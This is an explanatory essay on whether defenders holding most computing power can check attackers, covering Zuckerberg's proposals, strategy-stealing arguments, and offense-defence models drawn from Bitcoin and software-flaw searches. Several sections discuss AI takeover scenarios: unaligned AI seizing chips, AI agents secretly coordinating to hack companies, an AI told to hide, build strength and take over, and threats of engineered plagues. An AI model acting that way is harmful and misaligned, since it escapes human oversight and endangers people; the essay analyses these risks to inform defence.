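# Proposals to keep more computing power with defenders than with attackers

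## What the proposals say and what computing power means here

Some people who expect artificial intelligence (AI) to become very powerful think society can live with almost everyone having it, including criminals, as long as those who protect others can run more of it than those who would do harm. Running AI takes computing power, or "compute", so the defenders would need more compute than the attackers. The clearest published statement of this idea is a July 2024 letter by Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, which accompanied a new set of the company's Llama language models. Time magazine reported that he expected governments and large companies to use their own AI to police smaller actors who misuse freely available systems. He wrote that as long as everyone has models of a similar generation, institutions with more compute "will be able to check bad actors with less compute".

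The clause about similar models is important. If both sides run the same model, they differ in how much of it they can run, but if one side has a better model, comparing their computing power may be irrelevant. In practice, the models available to each side have been only roughly similar. A November update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) put the best downloadable models less than a year behind the best ones that developers keep on their own servers. Such a gap favours whoever can use the leading models, which will often but not always be the defender.

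Zuckerberg's letter also assumes that defenders can turn extra compute into protection. Andrea Miotti, who directs the AI safety group Control AI, objected in Time that attackers need to succeed only once but defenders must succeed every time, and that a virus can kill within days while a treatment may take years to deploy. *Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026) raises a similar concern that, even if public institutions have a major advantage in compute, designing and releasing a bioweapon with AI may be much easier than making a vaccine and getting it to a population. Vaccines need trials and factories as well as compute. The objection is weaker for software flaws, because computers can do much of the defender's work.

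Two years later, Zuckerberg repeated the claim in stronger terms in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay on superintelligence (AI beyond human ability) that he signed on 10 August 2026. He writes that people in a free society own tools that can do harm, but the police and the military have more weapons and gather more intelligence. He predicts that defenders will have more compute, will get more out of the same models with it, and will sometimes have better models too. He also lays down a rule that defenders "must always have a greater balance of power and resources". The rule requires action only where defenders wouldn't end up with more compute anyway. He doesn't show in either text that having most of the compute is enough to win, which would take a more formal argument about resources.

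The rule is slightly at odds with the rest of the essay, which mostly argues against concentrated power. Zuckerberg says he worries more about centralisation than about any of the specific risks that others raise (Axios, *Zuckerberg*, 2026). His solution is for people, companies and governments to check one another, so that "the defenders" are many bodies rather than one. Meta also has a commercial stake in the argument. Matt Lane of the digital rights group Fight for the Future agreed that shared access to open systems helps people protect themselves, but added that only Meta would gain if everyone used Meta's systems (Chan and Ortutay, *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*, 2026).

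Sam Altman described an older version of the idea at the founding of OpenAI, based on the number of AIs instead of the computing power that Zuckerberg emphasizes. Elektor Magazine quotes Altman comparing AI with human society, where the good majority restrains the bad few. He thought it likely that many AIs would "work to stop the occasional bad actors". The number of AIs and the amount of computing power are closely related, because anyone who has a model can copy it for almost nothing, and the number of copies they can run at once depends on their chips.

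### Compute, training and inference

The second full edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines compute broadly as the hardware, software and infrastructure needed to develop and deploy AI. Comparing two sides requires something countable, which could be the chips each side owns, the operations those chips perform, or the money each side spends on either. These measures can give different results. A criminal group that rents a thousand chips for a weekend owns none, but in those two days it can perform as many operations as someone who owns a thousand. Renting is also more common than owning, according to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024).

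Developers first use compute to train a model. They run it over large amounts of data and repeatedly adjust its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training compute is usually measured in floating-point operations, each of which is a single calculation such as a multiplication. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, uses 10²⁵ operations in training as its threshold for treating a model as a systemic risk.

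Inference is running the finished model. It is measured in tokens, the small pieces of text, often parts of words, that a model reads or writes. Sellers commonly charge by the million tokens. Puri records that OpenAI's GPT-4 cost $120 per million output tokens in early 2023, and that the later GPT-4.1, which does about as well on many tests, cost roughly a fifteenth of that. A defender or an attacker with $12,000 could buy 100 million tokens at the old price and about 1.5 billion at the new one.

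Extra compute at inference helps in two ways. Its owner can run more copies of a model at once, each on a different piece of code or a different target. The owner can also let one copy write out more intermediate steps before it answers, which lets the same model solve harder problems. Bengio and colleagues call this inference-time scaling, and Zuckerberg presumably has it in mind when he expects defenders to get more intelligence from the same models.

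Whether an attacker can do any of this without permission depends on how the developer releases the model. With a closed-weight model, the weights stay on the developer's servers, users send in requests over the internet, and the developer can watch for misuse and bar an account. An open-weight model, such as Llama, is one that anyone can download and run on their own machines, out of the developer's sight. (Many people call such models open-source, though strictly that term also covers things like the training data and the freedom to use the model for any purpose, and Llama came with restrictions.)

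An attacker who downloads the weights also doesn't have to train the model. Sastry and colleagues point out that inference for all users generally takes many times as much compute as training, but a single user can do a great deal of it with far less compute than training took. So once the weights are public, defenders and attackers differ mainly in skill, access to materials, and how much compute they can use with the same model. It makes sense that the compute argument appeared in a defence of open release.

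### Why count chips and not data or algorithms

The policy side of the idea draws heavily on work by Sastry and colleagues, who asked which ingredient of AI a government could control. They rated compute, data, algorithms and talent on how easily outsiders can detect each one, how easily its holder can keep others from using it, how easily anyone can measure it, and how few suppliers it comes from. Compute was the only ingredient to get the top rating on any of these properties, and it did so on all four properties. Algorithms rated poorly on detection and on keeping others out, data on detection and on the number of suppliers, and talent on measurement.

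Large-scale training is hard to hide because it needs thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity. Only around 140 data centres in the world were in the largest size class in 2023. Whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, and capacity that one person is using is unavailable to anyone else. By contrast, anyone can copy an algorithm once it is published, and the US government failed when it tried to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s. Chips also have measurable speeds, so an inspector can work out total computing power by counting the chips and multiplying by their speed. Very few firms make these chips. When Sastry and colleagues wrote, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactured the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds.

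These ratings are judgements about compute in bulk, and they fail for small amounts. Puri took historical cases of disinformation, targeted phishing, voice-cloning fraud and deepfakes, broke each into the texts, images and recordings it would need, and measured how much computing it would take to generate them with small open models. Ten V100s, an old Nvidia data-centre chip, would exceed his upper estimate for every campaign. A buyer could get ten second-hand on eBay for some thousands of dollars, and no inspector is going to find them. Puri grants that nobody has fully proved that models of this size are good enough for the job.

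Sastry and colleagues call compute "ungovernable" if rules would fail to reach it or could reach it only by burdening everyone else too much. They expect this compute to do more every year as software and hardware improve. Puri's figures support this: across more than 5,000 open models, the model size needed for a given test score fell about tenfold in a year. Sastry and colleagues suggest using powerful, governable compute to defend against whatever people might do with the rest, for example in cybersecurity and biosecurity. They call this kind of measure allocation, which means steering AI by changing which actors and projects get compute. They present the idea as an option, and not all of them endorse it.

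### More for defenders, less for attackers, or a head start

Allocation can mean giving defenders more computing power. A government might pay to run the AI models that a hospital's security team uses to check its software, and Zuckerberg wants AI companies and cloud providers to build enough capacity for people to direct most of it. Allocation can also mean leaving attackers with less, as the United States tries to do to rival countries with its export controls on advanced chips. To let defenders start earlier, Zuckerberg also proposes that companies give the government unfinished versions of new models, so that engineers can repair critical systems before the models are released.

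A hypothetical example shows how the proposals' effects differ. Suppose defenders run 80 chips and attackers 20, all with the same model, a ratio of four to one. Giving the defenders another 80 chips raises the ratio to eight to one, but the attackers can still send as many fraudulent messages as before. Taking 10 chips from the attackers instead produces the same ratio and halves the number of messages they can send. Giving the defenders a new model two months before the attackers get it leaves the ratio at four to one. Once the attackers have the model too, the defenders' only remaining advantage from the head start is the repairs they made during those months.

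The better choice therefore depends on what determines the harm. If harm depends on the ratio of defenders' chips to attackers' chips, giving defenders more works as well as leaving attackers with fewer. If it depends on the volume of attacks, taking chips from attackers works better. If an attack needs at most ten chips, like the campaigns Puri studied, neither change prevents the attempt, because the attackers still have ten. Deeper cuts would also affect legitimate users. Puri found that ordinary business and academic jobs, such as predicting the structure of proteins, take more compute than any of those campaigns, so a limit low enough to stop fraudsters would block these jobs too.

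### Criminals, hostile states and AI that nobody controls

Zuckerberg's essay has several opponents in view, and a compute majority against one of them need not be a majority against another.

Governments and large companies together have far more compute than criminals and terrorists, and nobody seriously expects that to change. But that compute may not reach the people under attack. Hamza Tariq Chaudhry, a policy specialist at the AI-risk nonprofit Future of Life Institute, told Time that AI-powered cyberattacks and disinformation are a much greater danger to countries with young institutions and few resources, far from Silicon Valley. A health ministry in such a country may well have less compute than the gang attacking it.

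A hostile state has its own data centres, engineers and models, so defenders cannot be assumed to hold most of the computing power against one. The essay treats a lead of even two months over foreign developers as very valuable, and supports export controls for that reason. Who counts as a defender also depends on the opponent. China is the rival in Zuckerberg's account of American leadership, but Chinese banks and hospitals need protection from ransomware as much as American ones do, so their chips count as defenders' computing power against ransomware. Chaudhry adds that not all large actors are benevolent, and expects the most authoritarian states to use open models for their own purposes.

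The remaining opponent is AI itself, in what Bengio and colleagues call loss of control, a scenario in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. Zuckerberg again proposes a majority, with AI that people direct having more computing power than AI that directs itself. He concedes that a self-improving system might get so much more out of each chip that a small share would be enough. Ownership of chips is a poor guide to which side has more computing power here, since a company's chips count for the defence only while the AI on them does what the company wants. Chan and Ortutay report that critics of the essay pointed to at least three recent occasions when AI models, one of them Meta's, had hacked other companies.

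Suppose, again with invented figures, that American companies hold 60 per cent of the world's AI chips, a hostile state 30 per cent, and criminals 1 per cent. The companies have sixty times as many chips as the criminals and twice as many as the state. If an AI takes control of half of the companies' chips, it and the companies will each have 30 per cent, and the companies will have no advantage over it.

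## The argument that whoever holds most of the compute wins

The closest thing to a formal argument for Zuckerberg's claim comes from AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. In *Strategies for coalitions in unit-sum games*, Jessica Taylor proved that a large majority can keep its share of power in a certain class of games. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Paul Christiano (2019) then asked whether the contest between people and unaligned AI is similar enough to those games for the result to apply. Both write about resources in general, of which compute is one.

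### Ninety-nine groups against one

In Taylor's games, every player picks an action, and the rules turn all the actions into shares of a prize. The shares are never negative and always add up to one, which is why she calls the games unit-sum. Nobody can make the prize bigger or smaller, so whatever one player gains, the others lose. The games are also symmetric, meaning that if two players swapped actions, they would swap shares, so no player starts with better tools or a better position.

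Suppose there are 100 players, and one of them is a rival to the other 99. The rival can choose its action by any method, including at random. If the others all use the same method, then by symmetry each of the 100 can expect a 1 per cent share, so the 99 together can expect 99 per cent. If the rival is a team of several players, the majority divides into teams of that size, and each team uses the rival team's method. The general theorem is that a coalition with at least (k − 1)/k of the players, for any whole number k above 1, can secure an expected share of at least (k − 1)/k. In the example with 99 players against one, k is 100.

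The majority doesn't have to be better organised than its rival, because each of its teams acts separately and needs only as much internal coordination as the rival team has. This helps because, as Taylor notes, a small group can probably spy on a large one more easily than the reverse. But the majority has to know the rival's method. Taylor also concedes that real players are in different places and can't just repeat one another's actions. They would have to copy the rival's way of turning its circumstances into a plan, and she leaves open how they could do that.

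The guarantee is much weaker for narrow majorities. A coalition with 60 per cent of the players can count on only half the prize, and one of Taylor's readers pointed out that no proof could improve on this in general. For example, suppose five players each choose red or blue, and those who chose the rarer colour share the prize. Two players can keep the other three from getting more than half by choosing different colours. If the three all choose the same colour, the one player who chose the other colour wins the whole prize for the pair. If the three split, the rarer colour has one player from each side, and each side gets half.

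In other games a bare majority can take nearly everything. In Taylor's example, players choose among, say, 1,000 possible actions, and the prize goes to whoever picked the most popular one. A majority that secretly agrees on a random action always wins, and each outsider has a one in 1,000 chance of guessing that action. The value of a lead therefore depends on the rules of the contest as well as the size of the lead.

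Even the 99 per cent result is weaker than Zuckerberg's argument requires, because it leaves the rival with 1 per cent. That is a small loss if the prize is influence over the distant future, which is what Taylor and Christiano had in mind. But if 1 per cent of the world's compute is enough to design a pandemic or rob a hospital, defenders have to stop the attacker, and keeping a proportionate share does not do that.

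### The strategy-stealing assumption

The name "strategy-stealing" comes from the theory of board games. In some games, such as noughts and crosses, an extra move never hurts. The second player then can't have a strategy that always wins, because the first player could make any opening move and use that strategy instead. "Stealing" here means only that the same strategy is available to both players.

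Christiano imagines that unaligned AI controls 1 per cent of the world's resources and humans control the rest. If 99 groups of humans could each do as well as the AI, Taylor's result would leave humans with 99 per cent of the influence over the future. Christiano assumes that they can, meaning that for any strategy the AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has a counterpart that captures about as much "flexible influence". Influence is flexible if people can decide later what to do with it, which they need because they don't yet know what they want in the long run. If an unaligned AI makes money by trading, for instance, an aligned AI can trade in the same way and put the money in its owner's account.

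He thinks the assumption is only approximately true, but close enough to use as a default while looking for ways it could fail, of which he lists eleven. Readers were more doubtful. Twenty-three of them estimated the probability that the approximation is good enough to act on, and their answers ranged from 5 to 75 per cent, with a median of 28.

Applied to compute, the argument needs several conditions, and most of them are about something other than the number of chips.

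| Condition | What has to be true | What it mainly depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Equal efficiency | A chip does as much for defenders as for attackers | Compute, together with skill and alignment |
| No decisive first strike | Neither side can eliminate the other before it responds | Weapons technology and earlier preparation |
| Knowledge of the opponent | Defenders know that an attacker exists and what it is doing | Secrecy |
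| Coordination | Defenders don't work against one another | Willingness and law |
| Influence can wait | Defenders will gather influence now and decide its use later | Willingness |

Defenders can also use extra compute to search for hidden attackers or to repair software before an attack. But they have to decide to do so, and they need permission to search.

### When a defender's chip does less

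Christiano considers misalignment the most important way the assumption could fail. If developers can build very capable AI but can't align it, building it is a good strategy only for someone who happens to share the AI's goals. Everyone else would be using their chips to run systems that don't serve their interests. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, agreed that humans with aligned AI, 99 per cent of resources and no infighting would probably keep their share. He was less sure how they would reach that position, because in the scenarios that most worried him, people fail to align AI, deploy it anyway, and lose most of the resources to it. The 99-to-1 case made more sense to him if people had mostly solved alignment and someone built an unaligned system by accident or out of malice.

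Several of the other failures also arise because some goals are easier to pursue than others. Organisations that chase short-term measures such as profit may outcompete those with subtler aims. A simple ideology may spread more easily than a complicated one, and people with complicated values can't copy that advantage. Each generation also replaces its predecessors' values with its own. Christiano calls this the most obvious historical failure of strategy-stealing, but it doesn't worry him much, partly because he thinks later generations may be wiser.

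Unaligned AIs might also cooperate more easily than humans. If their goals are explicit, they could agree on a compromise and pursue it together, while humans quarrel over how to run a joint venture. Christiano thinks people have adequate ways to settle such disputes, such as dividing the proceeds, voting on how to use them, or holding a lottery for control. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who raised many of the objections to the essay, was less confident that coordination gets easier over time.

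Dai's main objection is about keeping AI under human control. He argued that a human user makes many kinds of mistakes that an ideal strategist wouldn't, and that an AI that defers to the user will repeat them, while an unaligned AI won't. If the user has to understand a plan before approving it, the defending AI also can't use any plan too subtle for the user to follow. Christiano replied that the aligned AI would search for good plans with the same procedure the unaligned one uses, rather than watch its rival and copy what it sees. And if the user expects other agents' resources to turn out more useful, the AI serves the user best by going after the same ones.

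Dai answered with an example from chess. A person playing against a superhuman program may know that the program is getting the better position, but be unable to stop it except by handing every move to a program of their own. In the comment Dai was answering, Christiano had said that he might be skipping steps and wouldn't have much time to continue. The question is still open, because handing over every move would make defenders competitive but give up the control that made their AI safe to use.

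The larger the defenders' lead in chips, the more cautious they can be without losing it. Suppose human supervision halves what they get from each chip. If they hold 99 per cent of the chips and attackers hold 1 per cent, they would still have about 98 per cent of the effective total. If they hold 60 per cent and a hostile state holds 30, supervision would leave the two sides level.

Efficiency can also change during the contest. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that if every AI grows exponentially at the same rate, the ratios between them stay the same, but if growth is faster than exponential, a small lead widens. His worst case is a sudden leap, such as a discovery that multiplies one party's compute by 100 and lets it find all the other improvements first. A leap of that size would bring an actor with 1 per cent of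 the compute about level with everyone else combined. The side with more compute is more likely, but not certain, to make such a discovery.

### Spending everything on the contest

People also want things other than influence. In Christiano's example, the AI puts all its resources into shaping the future and humans put in a tenth of theirs, so the AI ends up with about 10 per cent of the influence although it started with 1 per cent. Similarly, most of the chips that belong to law-abiding companies are busy with customers' requests, advertising and research, and protect nobody while they do that, whereas an attacker can use every chip for the attack.

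Christiano thought this would give unaligned AI a one-time advantage, which the majority could partly offset, for instance by taxing people who save. Dai thought even a one-time loss could be a large part of the future's potential value. Christiano agreed that he was worried about people who don't care about the long term, especially those who hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seems like a good idea at the time.

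A related problem is that someone who objects to certain ways of gaining resources can't copy a rival who uses them. Dai suggested that an AI might choose a method that causes a great deal of suffering so that decent opponents couldn't copy it. Christiano wasn't sure that was possible. Dai also argued that some important decisions may have to be made early, before much of the computation has happened, in which case influence saved for later would come too late to affect them.

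These objections are strongest when the whole future is at stake. For a bank defending itself against criminals, having goals besides security is mostly a budget problem, because the bank only needs to devote enough of its chips to security, not 99 per cent of them.

### Destruction is easier to threaten with 1 per cent

In a unit-sum game nobody can destroy the prize, but people and AI systems can destroy a great deal. Christiano notes that an AI that cares only about making paperclips could threaten to release an engineered plague, and people could not make the same threat back because the AI doesn't get ill. He adds that machines rely on complicated infrastructure, so either side may be the more vulnerable one. An attacker might also manipulate people instead of killing them, since an AI that does whatever its owner wants becomes dangerous once someone changes what the owner wants. People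 could protect themselves by avoiding almost all contact with strangers, but few would accept that.

A minority can use a threat to get more than its share. Christiano describes a world where 99 per cent of agents hold one set of values and 1 per cent hold another, and the minority threatens to destroy everything unless it gets half. The majority keeps 50 per cent if it gives in, and either 99 per cent or nothing if it refuses. It does better on average by giving in once it thinks the chance that the threat is real is above about one half. The majority can't make the same threat, because it would be risking 99 per cent to gain 1. Christiano had no firm view on how serious this problem is, but could imagine it being a big deal.

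An actor that can eliminate the others has no reason to bargain. If an actor with a 1 per cent share leaves everyone alone, it keeps that 1 per cent. If it attacks and has, to use made-up odds, a 5 per cent chance of ending up with everything and a 95 per cent chance of ending up with nothing, its average share is 5 per cent, so it gains by attacking. The majority could use the same strategy, as the assumption requires, but has little reason to, because striking first can raise its share by at most one percentage point. If the strike has more than a 1 per cent chance of ruining everything, the majority does better by waiting, as long as nobody is about to attack it.

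The actor with the most compute often won't know whether anyone is planning an attack. A small actor can hide from a large one, and Will Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses a case in which AI agents secretly coordinated to hack a company. A surprise attack leaves no time to copy the attacker's strategy.

This gives defenders an easier aim than perfect security. If they can reduce the chance of success from 5 per cent to below 1 per cent, an attacker who wants a larger share has no reason to try. This does not deter someone who wants destruction for its own sake. Christiano had judged recklessness a minor problem, because killing everyone on purpose is much easier than doing it by accident. Dai replied that people who want to kill everyone should then be on the list, and Christiano agreed that anyone who wants a barren universe has an advantage.

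Whether defenders can lower the odds enough depends on what they can do in advance. *An AI defense-offense symmetry thesis*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes a contest in which the defender first has time to build and the attacker then looks for a weakness. It argues that the defending AI needs broadly all the capabilities of the AI it defends against, much as security specialists need to know what hackers know. In the comments, its author distinguishes this from strategy-stealing. Preventing a pandemic is a different task from causing one, so being able to copy an attacker who causes one is not enough to prevent it.

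The essay gives one exception to its thesis, formal verification, in which engineers prove mathematically that a program can't fail in certain ways. A team did this for seL4, a small operating-system core. Such proofs rule out whole classes of attack without engineers having to find individual flaws as a hacker would. Where such methods exist, early work by defenders can be worth more than later work by attackers, but no comparable proof exists for human bodies.

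*AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* gives the strongest form of this difficulty, which it calls the "single domain theorem": if attackers can win in just one domain that is sufficient for takeover, the entire defence fails. This follows almost directly from the word "sufficient", so the argument depends on whether any such domain exists. The essay rates biology as strongly favouring offence and computer security as moderately favouring it, but calls these ratings speculative. It recommends several imperfect layers of protection, so that an attacker who gets through one may be stopped by the next. Layers help more against an attack that takes many steps than against one that needs only a short sequence of actions, because each step gives defenders another chance to notice the attack.

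### Careful majorities and reckless minorities

Christiano's own answer to many of these problems is that a majority can stop a minority from doing something bad instead of copying it. This is close to what Zuckerberg proposes, and it assumes that the majority is willing to act.

In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, Seth Herd assumes that developers build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with abilities as broad as a person's, and that it follows its owners' orders. The first owners could try to prevent everyone else from building one, but they would probably have to sabotage rival projects and then monitor the world. This might fail or escalate to nuclear war, and Herd expects most of them to hold back. More and more people would then get AGI that can improve itself, until one of them tells it to hide, build up its strength and take over. Herd thinks the first to abandon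 restraint would probably win. He compares the situation to a prisoner's dilemma played only once, with more players joining all the time.

Steven Byrnes reached similar conclusions in a 2022 essay, *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* As Herd describes it, Byrnes concentrates on unaligned AGI that attacks before societies have secured their networks and might set off a full nuclear exchange. Herd finds this less likely than his own scenario, because he expects order-following AI mostly to work and its first owners to avoid apocalyptic attacks. The two disagree about who attacks, but in both accounts the attacker doesn't need most of the resources. Byrnes was also one of the readers who rated Christiano's assumption, and he gave it 20 per cent.

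One of Herd's readers saw a contradiction. If whoever attacks first wins, a careful owner could also act first and prevent the danger. But if prevention is too hard even for the first owner, a reckless attacker can't secure a victory either, because someone else can build a new AGI and displace the attacker. Another reader answered that an action can succeed and still be bloody, so careful people may keep postponing it while it becomes bloodier. This answer seems right, because Herd assumes that the two actors differ in how much bloodshed they will accept, and that difference removes the contradiction.

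Other readers questioned the assumption that attack is so much easier than defense. One thought it was plausible for biotechnology but not for most other fields. Another expected every owner to have superhuman advice, including a warning if a race was heading for disaster and a cooperative alternative. Good advice would help owners avoid mistakes, but it wouldn't dissuade an owner who understands the risk and accepts it.

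Herd offers nuclear weapons as a partial precedent for restraint, since the world has so far survived with nine nuclear powers. A reader suggested that more participants might strengthen deterrence, because an aggressor would face everyone else. After the discussion, Herd still thought none of the suggestions solved the problem, though a handful of governments might manage for a while, but not indefinitely. He hopes the first governments to talk with such a system will be frightened enough to agree on a moratorium and use their AI to enforce it.

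Christiano is also not very optimistic that a majority with the means to stop a minority would be willing to use them. In a later essay, *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, he accepts that even if everyone agreed that powerful AI was a risk, there is a good chance the world would respond in a "totally unproductive way".

The law is another reason for defenders to hesitate. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* notes that a defending AI has to obey the law, while an attacking one can take over other people's servers and spend stolen money. Acting legally also has advantages for defenders, such as public trust and help from the authorities. But if a hostile AI gathers power without breaking any law, a company with a hundred times as many chips still has no legal right to shut it down.

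## What mathematical models say about the ratio of attack to defence

In Bitcoin, the side with most of the computing power wins because the inventor designed the rules that way. In models of the search for software flaws and of layered defences, the value of a lead in computing power varies over time and is sometimes very small.

### Bitcoin, where the majority wins

Bitcoin records payments in a public series of blocks, each holding a batch of transactions. Computers called miners compete to add the next block by solving a puzzle that can be solved only by trial and error, so a miner's chance of adding it equals the miner's share of the computing power. This system is called proof of work. If two versions of the record conflict, everyone follows the one that took the most work to produce, which is normally the longest. Nakamoto argued in *Bitcoin*, the paper that introduced the currency,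 that the record is secure as long as honest miners together have more computing power than any cooperating group of attackers.

The main threat is double spending. An attacker pays a merchant, collects the goods, and then publishes another version of the record in which the money went back to the attacker. This works only if the attacker's version becomes longer than the honest one. Let q be the attacker's share of the computing power and p the honest miners' share. An attacker who is z blocks behind will eventually catch up with probability (q/p)^z if q is smaller than p, and is certain to catch up otherwise.

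The formula comes from considering one block at a time. Suppose the attacker is one block behind, and let r be the probability of ever catching up. With probability q, the attacker finds the next block and catches up. With probability p, the honest miners find it, and the attacker is then two blocks behind and catches up with probability r². So r = q + pr², and when q is smaller than p, the solution that applies is r = q/p. Making up z blocks means doing this z times in a row, which has probability (q/p)^z.

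An attacker with 30 per cent of the computing power who is six blocks behind has a (0.3/0.7)⁶ chance of catching up, or about 0.6 per cent. With 20 per cent of the power, as in the earlier example of 80 chips against 20, the chance is about 0.02 per cent.

The merchant's risk is higher than this, because the attacker starts working on the other version in secret as soon as the payment goes out, and may have several blocks ready when the merchant counts the sixth. Nakamoto's formula for this case weights each possible amount of secret progress by its probability. For an attacker with 30 per cent of the power, it gives a risk of about 13 per cent if the merchant waits for six blocks and 4 per cent for ten. Ozisik and Levine (2017), in *An Explanation of Nakamoto's Analysis of Double-spend Attacks*, found a small error in the formula. The attacker has to overtake the honest miners, not just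 draw level, and so needs one more block than Nakamoto assumed.

Honest miners with a narrow majority still win, but the merchant has to wait much longer to be sure of it. At about ten minutes per block, getting the risk below 0.1 per cent takes 5 blocks (just under an hour) if the attacker has 10 per cent of the power, 24 blocks (four hours) if the attacker has 30 per cent, and 340 blocks (more than two days) if the attacker has 45 per cent. The merchant also has to guess the attacker's share, which, as Ozisik and Levine note, is hard to find out and can change if someone brings in new machines.

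They also find it odd that Nakamoto's attacker can afford to go on for ever but can't buy more computing power, which they compare to having endless money for petrol but none for a faster car. An attacker with exactly half the power is certain to catch up only if it never gives up. If it starts six blocks behind and quits after falling another six behind, its chance of catching up is one in two. An attacker with plenty of money would do better to rent enough machines for a majority.

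Several features of Bitcoin make the majority decisive, and most other conflicts lack them. Attackers and defenders do the same work, so a chip is equally useful to both. Miners earn new coins for adding blocks, so their chips defend the record without anyone having to decide to defend it. Even a successful attacker can only take back their own recent payments, and can't create coins or take other people's. The total amount of computing power doesn't affect who wins. If both sides double theirs, their shares stay the same, and the system makes the puzzle harder so that blocks keep arriving at the same rate.

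Security researchers disagree about how closely searching for software flaws with AI resembles proof of work. One difference that matters for the mathematics is that a program has particular flaws, and once a defender finds and fixes one, nobody can exploit it any more.

### Finding flaws before the attacker does

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, modelled this kind of search. They describe a conflict by a contest success function, a formula F(A, D) for the result an attacker can expect from investing A when the defender invests D. In their model of software, the investments are effort spent looking for flaws, and the result is the number of zero-days the attacker gets, meaning flaws the attacker has found and the defender hasn't. One unit of effort finds one flaw on average until there are none left. If the software has N flaws, the expected number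 of zero-days is

E[S] = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

The first factor is the number of flaws the attacker finds, and the rest of the formula is the share of all flaws that the defender has missed. Multiplying the two assumes that the sides search independently, so the defender is no more likely to have found the attacker's flaws than any others.

If a program has 100 flaws and each side puts in 10 units of effort, the attacker finds 10 flaws, the defender also finds one of those 10, and the attacker is left with 9 zero-days. With 50 units each, the attacker has 25 zero-days. With 100 each, the defender has found every flaw and the attacker has none. The ratio of effort is one to one throughout, but increasing effort on both sides first helps the attacker and later helps the defender. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this OD-scaling, for offensive-then-defensive.

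A lead for the defender lowers these numbers without changing the pattern. If the defender always puts in four times as much as the attacker, the attacker can expect 2.25 zero-days when the defender puts in 10 units, 6.25 at 50 units, which is the worst case for the defender, and none at 100. The amount each side puts in therefore matters as well as the ratio. A defender who puts in 95 units against an attacker's 95 can expect to face fewer than five zero-days, which is better than having a fourfold lead at 50 units.

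Garfinkel and Dafoe measure the offence-defence balance in two ways. Success-from-a-ratio is how well the attacker can expect to do when the defender invests a given multiple of what the attacker invests, as in the figures above. Ratio-for-success is the defender's investment divided by the smallest investment that would give the attacker a given result, such as one expected zero-day. A larger number means an easier attack. If the defender has found 50 of the 100 flaws, half of what the attacker finds will be new, so the attacker needs two units of effort to expect one zero-day, and the ratio is 25. If the defender has found 90, the attacker needs 10 units and the ratio is 9. If the defender has found 99, the attacker needs all 100 units and the ratio is just below one.

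Older definitions expressed the balance as a single number. Garfinkel and Dafoe quote Sean Lynn-Jones, whose example of a three-to-one balance was a state that has to spend $3 million to defeat one that spends $1 million. They point out that this implies $6 million would be just enough to defeat a state that spends $2 million, which may not be true. Zuckerberg's rule that defenders must always have more resources has the same weakness, because it sets a minimum ratio but no minimum amount. In this model, a defender with ten times the attacker's effort could meet the rule and still face several zero-days.

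They list four conditions that together are enough to produce OD-scaling:

- Local defence superiority: a defender who fully covers a point of attack stops nearly everything there. A flaw that the defender has fixed is of no use to the attacker.
- Defensive saturation: with enough investment, the defender can fully cover every point.
- Gap exploitation: at some lower level of investment, the attacker is likely to cover at least one point much better than the defender does.
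- Aggregative success: the attack as a whole fails if it fails at every point, and achieves something if it succeeds at any one of them.

France's Maginot Line is an example of a defence short of saturation. Before the Second World War, France fortified only some of its eastern border, partly because of the cost, and Germany attacked where the line did not reach. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible that the defence would have done notably better with twice the resources on both sides.

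Missile attacks on a warship probably fail the second condition. If each interceptor has a 70 per cent chance of stopping its missile and the ship fires two at every incoming missile, nine per cent of the missiles get through. On average, about one missile in a salvo of 10 would reach the ship, and nine in a salvo of 100. More spending on both sides at the same ratio only helps the attacker, unless the ship can fill the air with interceptors, and they would get in each other's way long before that. Garfinkel and Dafoe leave phishing and attacks with pathogens to future work, so their model gives no reason to expect that more compute on both sides will eventually favour defenders in biology.

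The assumption that the two sides search independently matters a great deal if both run the same AI model. At the opposite extreme, the model always finds flaws in the same order, so the side that searches longer finds everything the other side finds and more. An attacker who puts in no more effort than the defender then gets no zero-days, whether each side puts in 10 units or 100, so defenders need only a bare majority of compute, as in Bitcoin. Garfinkel and Dafoe found that any increase in overlap between the two sides' discoveries favours the defender, and suggested that highly optimised tools might overlap more than human searchers do.

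Garfinkel and Dafoe cite evidence that suggests human attackers and defenders find few of the same flaws. Eric Rescorla argued in 2005 that attackers are unlikely to have found the flaws that defenders find, so defenders gain little by looking. A 2017 RAND study, which Garfinkel and Dafoe consider the most sophisticated on the subject though not conclusive, supports him. Similar models may find similar flaws, so Zuckerberg's condition that everyone has models of a similar generation may help defenders in a way he doesn't mention. But it helps in this way only if defenders search the same code first and fix what they find. Garfinkel and Dafoe count everyone with an interest in fixing the software as a single defender, which assumes that whoever finds a flaw tells the people who can fix it.

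### When programmers keep adding flaws

Garfinkel and Dafoe's model leaves out new flaws, though they accept that in practice defenders would have to find flaws faster than new ones appear. Faghani (2026), in *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation*, modelled software that companies constantly change. The number of hidden flaws rises as programmers write new code and falls as defenders find flaws or remove old code, and the more flaws there are, the faster defenders find them. Defenders' searches can reduce the number of hidden flaws to zero only if programmers stop adding new ones.

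An invented example shows how this affects the value of compute. Suppose programmers add 10 flaws a month, and defenders find hidden flaws at a rate of 20 per cent a month. The number of hidden flaws settles at 50, where defenders find flaws as fast as programmers add them. If AI makes the search four times as fast, the number settles at 12.5, and if it doubles the speed again, at 6.25. Each doubling removes half as many flaws as the one before, and no amount of searching removes them all. Right after the first speed-up, defenders find flaws at a rate of 40 a month, which may be more than they can repair, but the rate falls back to 10 as the old flaws run out.

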